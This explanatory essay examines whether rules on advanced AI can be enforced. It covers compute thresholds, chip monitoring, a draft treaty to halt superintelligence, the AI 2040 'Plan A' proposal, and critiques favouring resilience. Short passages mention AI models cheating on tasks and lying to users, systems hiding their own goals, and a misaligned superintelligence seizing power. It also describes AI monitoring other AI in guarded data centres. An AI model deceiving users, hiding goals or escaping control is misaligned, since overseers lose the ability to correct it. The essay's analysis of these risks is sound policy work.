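# Enforcing Rules on AI: Whether It Can Last, and Whether It Makes the World Safer

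## What enforcing a rule on AI involves

Governments use treaties and national laws to control dangerous technologies, including nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. They set limits, check whether people keep to them and act against those who do not. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed similar controls for advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems such as large language models. Companies build these systems by training them, which means running very large calculations on specialised chips so that a model learns from data. Some proposals would require safety tests before a company releases a model. Others would cap the size of training runs, or halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. All of these proposals depend on enforcement capacity, the ability both to detect that someone has broken a rule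 and to stop or punish them.

That capacity raises two questions, which people often confuse. The first is whether a rule can stay enforceable as chips improve and the cost of building a given AI system falls. The second is whether the power to enforce the rule makes the outcome better, counting everything else its holders might do with that power. The answer can be yes to one and no to the other. A government might keep AI under tight control for decades and use that control to entrench itself, while a simple testing requirement might be well worth having even if it becomes easy to evade after five years.

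### Why agreement does not end the problem

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a formal game to analyse two rival states that both think a race to build ever stronger AI could end in disaster, and both promise to pause. Each does better if both pause than if both race, because it spends less, runs less risk and concedes nothing to a rival that has also stopped. But each still has an incentive to advance secretly, since a state that kept going while the other stood still could gain a decisive lead. A race by both also remains a stable outcome, even where a pause is possible.

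A country can't solve the problem by pausing alone, because its rival can catch up. In Gan's worked example, which uses assumed figures rather than measurements of any country, the weaker country starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, at first mostly by absorbing what the leader has already discovered. So each side wants to hold back only if the other does, and neither can see directly whether the other is doing so.

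The temptation to run a secret project depends on how dangerous each side believes AI to be. A government has little to gain from a secret project that it expects to lose control of, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will mostly see the potential gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement becomes more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that abandons it gives up more security.

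Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their weapons, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors see more than they need to check compliance. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France insisted on them. The most successful limits of the period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. AI developers have comparable secrets to protect, and an inspector with enough access to confirm what a data centre is computing may also be able to steal the model.

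### The chain of enforcement

Enforcing a rule on AI requires a rule precise enough to check, monitoring, a judgment that someone has broken the rule, a response, and control over those who respond. The simple example used below is a rule that nobody may train a model above a certain size until outside testers have approved the plan.

Enforcement starts with wording the rule so that inspectors can check compliance. They can check a number, but they cannot inspect a data centre for "harmful capabilities". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats translating broad goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in its own right. The translation usually loses part of the goal. For example, if a rule requires testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a developer can avoid the tests by training a smaller model and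 letting it compute for longer each time it answers a question, a technique known as inference scaling. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that this could in some cases yield the same capability from a hundredth of the training computation. The developer would be complying with the rule, but the risk that prompted it would remain.

Monitoring is the ongoing collection of information about chips, data centres, training runs or people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides it into three jobs: checking that known facilities follow the rule, tracking new chips into those facilities, and finding hidden chips. If the last job fails, a developer can run the forbidden training in a building that no inspector visits. Current practice falls well short of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's AI rules and a since-revoked US order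 both relied on figures that companies reported about themselves, with no independent technical check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no verification regime, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes. Negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks, according to an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks.

The next step is verification, which means using monitoring and other evidence to judge whether a party is keeping a rule. If a data centre draws more power than its declared work should need, the owner may be hiding a training run, or a meter may be faulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest escalating responses to such cases, from a request for clarification through focused investigations to a temporary pause of the chips and partial penalties.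 They also raise the problem of attribution, since the culprit could be the cloud company that owns the chips or the customer renting them, and a company may be acting with or without its government's support.

Mistaken suspicion can do as much harm as a missed violation. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war.

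Detecting a violation has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Possible responses include fines, sanctions, cutting off chip supplies, remote shutdown and, between states, cyber or military attack. Ikle observed in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that detection deters only those who expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. Most responses also hurt the party that imposes them. NIPP (2026), a US security-policy think tank, argues that the US government has typically been reluctant to confront treaty violations because it wanted to protect the negotiating process. With AI, a slow response may be no better than none if the violator finishes its model while other governments are still debating.

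Finally, enforcement requires control over the enforcers. Whoever can switch off a rival's chips for breaking a rule can also switch them off for other reasons, or exempt its own projects. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with monitoring devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of them. If this control fails, an enforcer may continue the forbidden activity in its own data centres while the rule still binds everyone else. The failure can also undermine the earlier step of inspection, because parties that see inspectors serving another purpose have good reason to shut them out, as Iraq did.

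Baker and colleagues observe that a rational violator picks the least-watched route, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it on that route. In an invented example, inspectors might catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres. A careful violator would then hide a data centre and face a 20 percent chance of detection. If the verifier recognises the evidence for what it is half the time, and governments act on half of those findings, the chance of any consequence falls to 5 percent.

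### Why most proposals regulate compute

Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and compute (the processing power used to train or run AI systems), and a rule could target any of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates each on whether outsiders can detect it, whether an owner can keep others from using it, whether anyone can measure it, and whether only a few firms supply it. The ratings are the authors' judgments.

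| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Measurable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Chips are easier to control than algorithms, largely because they are physical. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A chip sits in one place and does one party's work at a time. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to the research group Epoch AI, and large training runs need thousands of them, along with buildings, cooling and power lines that are hard to conceal. Few firms can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic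 chips, the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies produce the high-speed memory.

All this helps only as long as dangerous systems need a lot of chips. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this, listing better algorithms, better hardware and small specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of their approach.

Rules on compute measure it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it performs per second. A modest cluster of chips can complete a large training run if it runs for long enough, just as a slow car can cover a long distance. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which an activity must be reported, licensed or stopped. The EU's AI Act,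 for instance, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. The conversion uses the chips' rated speeds, and real performance can differ.

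The revoked US order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 chip's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand chips would take about two months. Actual training would take longer because it runs below the rated speed. A facility with ten thousand H100s draws roughly 10 megawatts and would hold less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

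### Rules for companies and agreements between states

Within one country, the enforcer has authority over the parties bound by the rule. A regulator with the necessary legal powers can demand records, enter a data centre, fine a company or withdraw its licence, and courts can settle disputes about what the rule means. A company that dislikes the rule can lobby against it or move abroad, but it cannot lawfully exempt itself while operating in the country.

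States have no such authority over them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects violations of an AI agreement to lead to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, as with other treaties. Finke argues that unless states gain a technical means of halting each other's chips, concern for its reputation would be a great power's main reason to comply. Many treaties also let members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons allows withdrawal over "extraordinary events", and North Korea announced its withdrawal under that clause, though the United Nations does not recognise it. Even the best-developed inspection system separates checking from punishing. The International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance with nuclear rules and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the Security Council.

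International and domestic enforcement depend on each other. An agreement between states works only if each government can control the companies on its own territory, and domestic rules weaken when governments fear foreign rivals. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals to avoid falling behind. That fear has a real basis. In Gan's model, a domestic ceiling on risk lowers the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance if the follower keeps racing, because the follower catches up when both have highly capable systems.

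### Two bad outcomes and three positions

People who disagree about enforcement are mostly weighing the same two dangers. One is a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control or that someone misuses, for example to build biological weapons or attack power grids. The other is lasting domination by a state, a company or a small group. At the extreme this becomes lock-in, a political order so well protected that nobody can change it for a very long time. Enforcement can reduce one danger while increasing the other. Strict control of compute might prevent a catastrophe but make whoever holds that control impossible to challenge. An unregulated race might also end in domination by the winner.

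There are three positions on these dangers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that a verified agreement led by the United States and China can prevent superintelligence from arriving before anyone can build it safely. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argue that restrictions on AI will keep eroding because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals catch up within months. They think societies should instead work on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Others see the enforcement powers as the greater danger. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab* describes this danger as the "extraordinary authority over information and private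 enterprise" that governments would gain.

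## The case that enforceable rules can prevent the worst outcomes

Supporters of strict enforcement argue that some technologies are too dangerous for governments to rely on goodwill or on punishing people after the harm is done. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes this argument about technology in general, including weapons, biology and AI. Two more recent proposals apply similar reasoning to AI and set out detailed rules. One is a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, and the other is a plan for the United States and China to slow it down together.

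### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

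His main example is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If bombs were easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would only delay the problem, because scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Governments could not remove glass and metal from the economy. Eventually somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity, and others would do the same.

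The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

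- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups on their territory from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

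Bostrom settles on policing and governance by ruling out the alternatives. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing the most dangerous branches helps, but not for long if defence remains much harder than attack. Changing people's motives achieves little, because one willing person with a sufficiently powerful weapon is enough to cause a disaster. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

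Preventive policing uses surveillance close enough to intercept individuals while they are still preparing an attack. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Global governance addresses the danger from states. If a new weapon strongly favours whoever strikes first, even a normal government with perfect control of its own citizens may feel compelled to use it. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might create such a situation.

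He also argues against waiting until the danger is obvious, because a surveillance system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Agreements between states take even longer. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. One option he considers is to build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused, though he accepts that this could make oppression more likely.

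The economist Robin Hanson replied that world government is also dangerous, because the mood of a ruling elite changes over time and can become self-destructive. When there are many rival nations, the others can survive one nation's ruinous choice, but a single government could impose that choice on everyone. Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, offers no verdict on whether stronger policing and governance would be good overall, and says that the case for them is only about as strong as the hypothesis is likely. His argument therefore can't settle how much surveillance to accept, but it does show that leaving things as they are is also risky.

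Bostrom thinks some dangers can be reduced without watching everyone. If a dangerous activity depends on scarce equipment, controlling that equipment gives some protection. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Proposals to control AI chips take the same approach. They can work only while the chips are hard to obtain, more like enriched uranium than glass.

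### A treaty to halt progress

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues, sets out a draft treaty that could postpone superintelligence for decades. They worry mainly about alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that people intend. Training shapes a model's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can edit those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Models already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently take power from humans, leaving them no chance to correct the mistake.

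The treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Developers could carry out smaller runs freely, and people could keep using existing models. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a five-hundredth of the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

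A second rule would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Someone training a model secretly on 16 H100s at their full rated speed would need about a year to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and real training is slower than that. But the same chips could pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under four days, so the limit on chips does much less to enforce the lower threshold.

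Inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones. Although new production will soon far exceed the current stock, Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small their share of the total. They also reject a voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors at the facilities would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuing physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later allow more kinds of use with fewer inspections.

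The most controversial part of the draft restricts research. A limit on computation alone would weaken every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The draft uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run just below the monitoring threshold would produce a model as capable as one trained at the banned level today. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind current language models, which delivered roughly two years' worth of improvement. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

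The treaty would therefore forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, while protecting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs, where an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

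A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement and could later admit other powerful states. A small council could change the rules more quickly, for instance to lower a threshold. Each of the two countries could use its own intelligence services to check on the other, so neither would have to trust an international inspectorate. The restrictions would end only under demanding conditions, which might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

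Scher and colleagues believe that all this would be "technically sufficient" to hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. Nobody has tried such a system, and they acknowledge that the success of the verification and enforcement measures is hard to predict. Their judgment also dates from November 2025, when the draft appeared. By their estimate of progress, each year of delay lets a developer get three times as much out of a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

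They also argue that resilience is not enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even if defence wins in the end, there may be a period when attackers can use AI to break into vital computer systems that nobody has yet secured. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

### Plan A: slowing down together

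*AI 2040* (2026) proposes letting AI continue to improve under joint control. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The proposal, called Plan A, is a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

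Under the rules on chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes them, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. (Astral Codex Ten is the blog of Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but speaks for himself.) Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they had declared. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, the two countries would rely on cruder switches.

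These halt switches exist because neither government trusts the other. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can stop the violator's chips without first persuading an international body that a violation occurred, though it would have to expect the same treatment in return. *Introducing Plan A*, also on Astral Codex Ten, calls the arrangement "trustless", meaning that each country should gain from it even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

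Both governments would then set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause when systems were about as capable as the best human experts. Companies would keep these expert-level systems in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor what the expert-level systems did. Large numbers of the expert-level systems would work on alignment. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue indefinitely, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

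Companies would also have to publish their research, including the algorithms they use for training. Kokotajlo argues that this would help outsiders spot unsafe practices and see what values a company was building into its systems. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, so that no single firm or government held all the most capable AI. The drawback is a ban, from 2030, on training new open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), because a developer cannot keep safeguards on a model it has given away. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban but drop the duty to publish.

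Publishing algorithms seems to conflict with keeping secret projects weak. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan addresses this by getting most progress from more chips and holding back algorithmic improvements, because algorithms spread to secret projects and chips don't. But this means that if the deal collapsed after years of building, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, Kokotajlo says. He therefore wants governments to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it breaks down.

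### Why not simply stop?

Plan A and the draft treaty differ most on how long to delay advanced AI. Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting decades. Arms control agreements tend to break down, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The project expects inspectors to trace about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and it calculates that a secret effort using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous systems on equipment too small to find. Delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that advanced AI might help reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

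The faster schedule depends on using human-level AI to solve alignment, and Scher and colleagues doubt that step. Early systems might not be good enough at the research, and more capable ones might have goals of their own and hide them. Kokotajlo accepts much of this, but he thinks humans working alone would probably need more than a decade. He therefore sees a choice between a very long halt and help from AI systems that nobody fully trusts. To prefer Plan A is to worry more about the agreement collapsing than about those systems failing, and the question remains open within the project. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors said that the long halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, "might even be better than Plan A".

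A halt also requires fewer decisions from the governments once it is in place, because its main limit can stay where it is, or tighten, until the council is satisfied that the danger has passed. A rising ceiling needs a new decision each time it moves. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but includes no procedures for making decisions. If American experts thought the next generation of systems was safe and Chinese experts disagreed, then without a rule for resolving the dispute, either government might have to choose between giving way and threatening to shut everything down.

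Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. He still favours it because he believes that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans. These are one forecaster's personal estimates, but they illustrate that supporters of enforcement need only show that it is considerably safer than the race it replaces.

### What both plans take for granted

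Neither plan can start without political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not exist. They propose to begin with easier steps, such as measures to build confidence between governments. Kokotajlo's team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance. In its scenario, governments act only around 2028 or 2029, after a series of alarming AI systems. But Scher and colleagues want the rules in place before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. The events most likely to persuade governments may therefore come too late for rules on training alone to be enough.

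Both plans also assume that only a few companies can make AI chips. Alexander points out that all the important designers and factories are in the United States, China or places that depend closely on one of them. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute, because the project estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If makers of consumer devices were on course to double their output, Plan A would have governments limit production or require chips that cannot train AI.

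An agreement needs both the United States and China, because they lead in AI and have the most influence over other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Alexander thinks China has a reason to accept a deal because it is behind and the deal would enforce a tie. China might also sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain from slowing the United States even if the secret project failed. This objection is weaker if, as Kokotajlo believes, Chinese progress mostly builds on American progress, because a slower United States would also give China less to copy.

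### States outside the agreement

Bostrom argues that near-universal membership might not be enough. Suppose one malicious use of a biological technique could cause a pandemic that killed billions. If every state but one prevented such misuse, everyone's safety would depend on the one that didn't. Bostrom compares that state to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it is well governed and refuses to monitor its citizens only because its constitution protects their privacy. Scher and colleagues similarly reason that superintelligence would threaten everyone, wherever it was built.

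Sources disagree about how many states could play this role. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the rules on others, the next developer would catch up, likely in a couple of years. Alexander thinks other countries do not strictly need to take part, because none of them can do much with AI. The two views can be reconciled, because a country without chip factories depends on suppliers that the United States and China can control. It poses little threat as long as they cut off its supply. If the two governments stopped their own projects but went on selling chips, such a country could continue where they had left off.

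Both plans offer outsiders reasons to join. Members of the treaty would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A promises them data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create, though little say over the rules. For states that still refuse, the treaty provides for export controls and sanctions, then action to disrupt their projects if those fail. These measures become harder to apply as more countries learn to make chips, or as dangerous systems need fewer chips.

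An outsider could also wreck the agreement without building a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to weigh the risk that it succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Leaders would face the same choice over a project in a country that never joined. If the United States or China decided it could not stop such a project in time, it would have a reason to resume its own, and the other would then have little reason to hold back.

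## The case that AI rules cannot stay enforceable

The draft treaty and Plan A both depend on AI chips staying scarce enough for a few governments to control. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubt that any control of this kind can last. They are replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify extraordinary government action. They criticize nonproliferation, which means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors, through measures such as export controls on chips, licences to build or release powerful models, and bans on open-weight models.

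### Why controls would have to keep widening

Kapoor and Narayanan begin with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They consider this effort enormous, but they accept that the need for enriched uranium made the policy at least partly enforceable.

They see no equivalent for AI. The core techniques are public, and rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a state. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering that cost for everyone else.

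A government determined to keep enforcing its rules would therefore need more controls. Limiting chip exports does little to keep a capability away from criminals if they can download a model nearly as good as the best, or pay to use the best one over the internet. So the government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable closed ones (those whose developers keep the weights private), and eventually decide which models and research anyone may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect governments to keep these powers after the present worry has passed, because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses.

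All this effort would protect a single chokepoint. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could remove it, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences. According to the 2025 essay, fewer developers would also mean more applications built on the same model, so one flaw could expose them all. Worms spread through Windows computers in the 2000s for the same reason.

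Events in 2026 give mixed support to the prediction of ever wider controls. In June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to treat its newest models as export-controlled. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic then withdrew them from public release. But by December the company was selling a newer model to the public. The US government also considered banning open-weight models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The prediction fits the strictest proposals better. Plan A includes a ban on training new open-weight models, and the draft treaty forbids some research. Both state how far their controls would extend, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask, but those controls would go far beyond export controls.

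### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose every rule, but they think a more extraordinary intervention needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive measure would also reduce the risk. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how many of three features it has. It may be precautionary, restricting people because of expected harms rather than harms that have occurred. It may limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it may bypass normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention and export controls on chips as a modest one.

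By this standard, the draft treaty has the first two marks, since it would restrict thousands of researchers who have harmed nobody. It would avoid the third if legislatures approved it in the usual way. Its supporters could accept all this and still defend the treaty, because they believe nobody could correct a superintelligence that had taken control.

### Resilience as the alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments invest in resilience, and their main example is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers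 did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of those systems and to reward security experts for finding flaws in systems other than technology companies' products.

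They take the same approach to biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from an AI model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

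Governments have done little to build resilience because it needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies and private bodies, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government has become bad at all of these. Restricting AI companies is easier, because the executive branch can often act alone. It is also morally satisfying, since the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. This explanation weakens their case a little, because if governments are too slow to protect hospitals, the choice may be between a flawed restriction and a defence that arrives late.

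Recent evidence on computer security is mixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws that came to light in October 2026, including one in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Lambert reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. But publishing fixes can also help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six versions, for roughly $1,000 each.

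### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, but he doubts, for three reasons, that they can control the development of more capable systems around the world.

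Compliance with AI rules is hard to verify because AI leaves little for inspectors to find. Enrichment plants and nuclear tests produce signs that satellites, seismometers and air samples can pick up. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but suppliers can flag orders for dangerous DNA, and a country planning an attack may vaccinate its own people first. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to detect. From outside, a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. He suggests that even a bedroom could serve as a laboratory.

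A person can run or adapt a small downloaded model in a bedroom, but training a leading one takes thousands of chips and megawatts of power. The comparison with weather forecasting is harder to answer, because finding a large data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are computing. An inspection system would have to determine that from inside the data centre.

Koonin's second constraint is self-interest. He compares AI with climate agreements, whose results have fallen well short of what was promised because cutting emissions has immediate costs and distant, shared benefits. A limit on AI would also require states to give up military power, so they would be more tempted to cheat as AI became more useful in war. Democracies would comply visibly, while closed authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply.

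The third constraint is that a halt to AI development would deprive voters of better diagnoses, new drugs and faster economic growth, whereas few of them lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to oppose a halt. He doesn't think public anger about AI would offset their opposition, because that anger is about how companies and police use AI rather than whether development should continue. The draft treaty would reduce the loss at first by letting people keep the models they have, but the benefits they gave up would grow with every year of the halt.

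Koonin would instead require American developers to keep records of their safety tests and open them to a government body. The government would also strengthen the country's defences and try to keep the lead in AI. He supports narrow international agreements too, such as one against using AI to design biological weapons. He models these agreements on the screening of DNA orders, a physical chokepoint like the one that supporters of chip controls rely on. But he warns that AI could weaken this screening by designing dangerous sequences that do not match any in the databases, which is also a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's biological defences.

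### When only one side complies

Some national-security writers turn Koonin's point about self-interest into a case against any deal with China. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that a treaty would restrain the United States and leave illiberal states free to catch up. Checking compliance would require deep access to models, data and private code, which they think no state would grant. Dodge and Hochberg go further, saying that China wants arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own members ignored it. They cite German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties as precedents.

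This is a strong objection to an agreement that leaves each government to police itself. It is weaker against Plan A, because halt switches would spare the United States from relying on Chinese courts. Dodge and Hochberg reply that verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email. But their objection applies to rules on how people use models, while Plan A and the draft treaty mainly require checks on who has chips and what they train on them.

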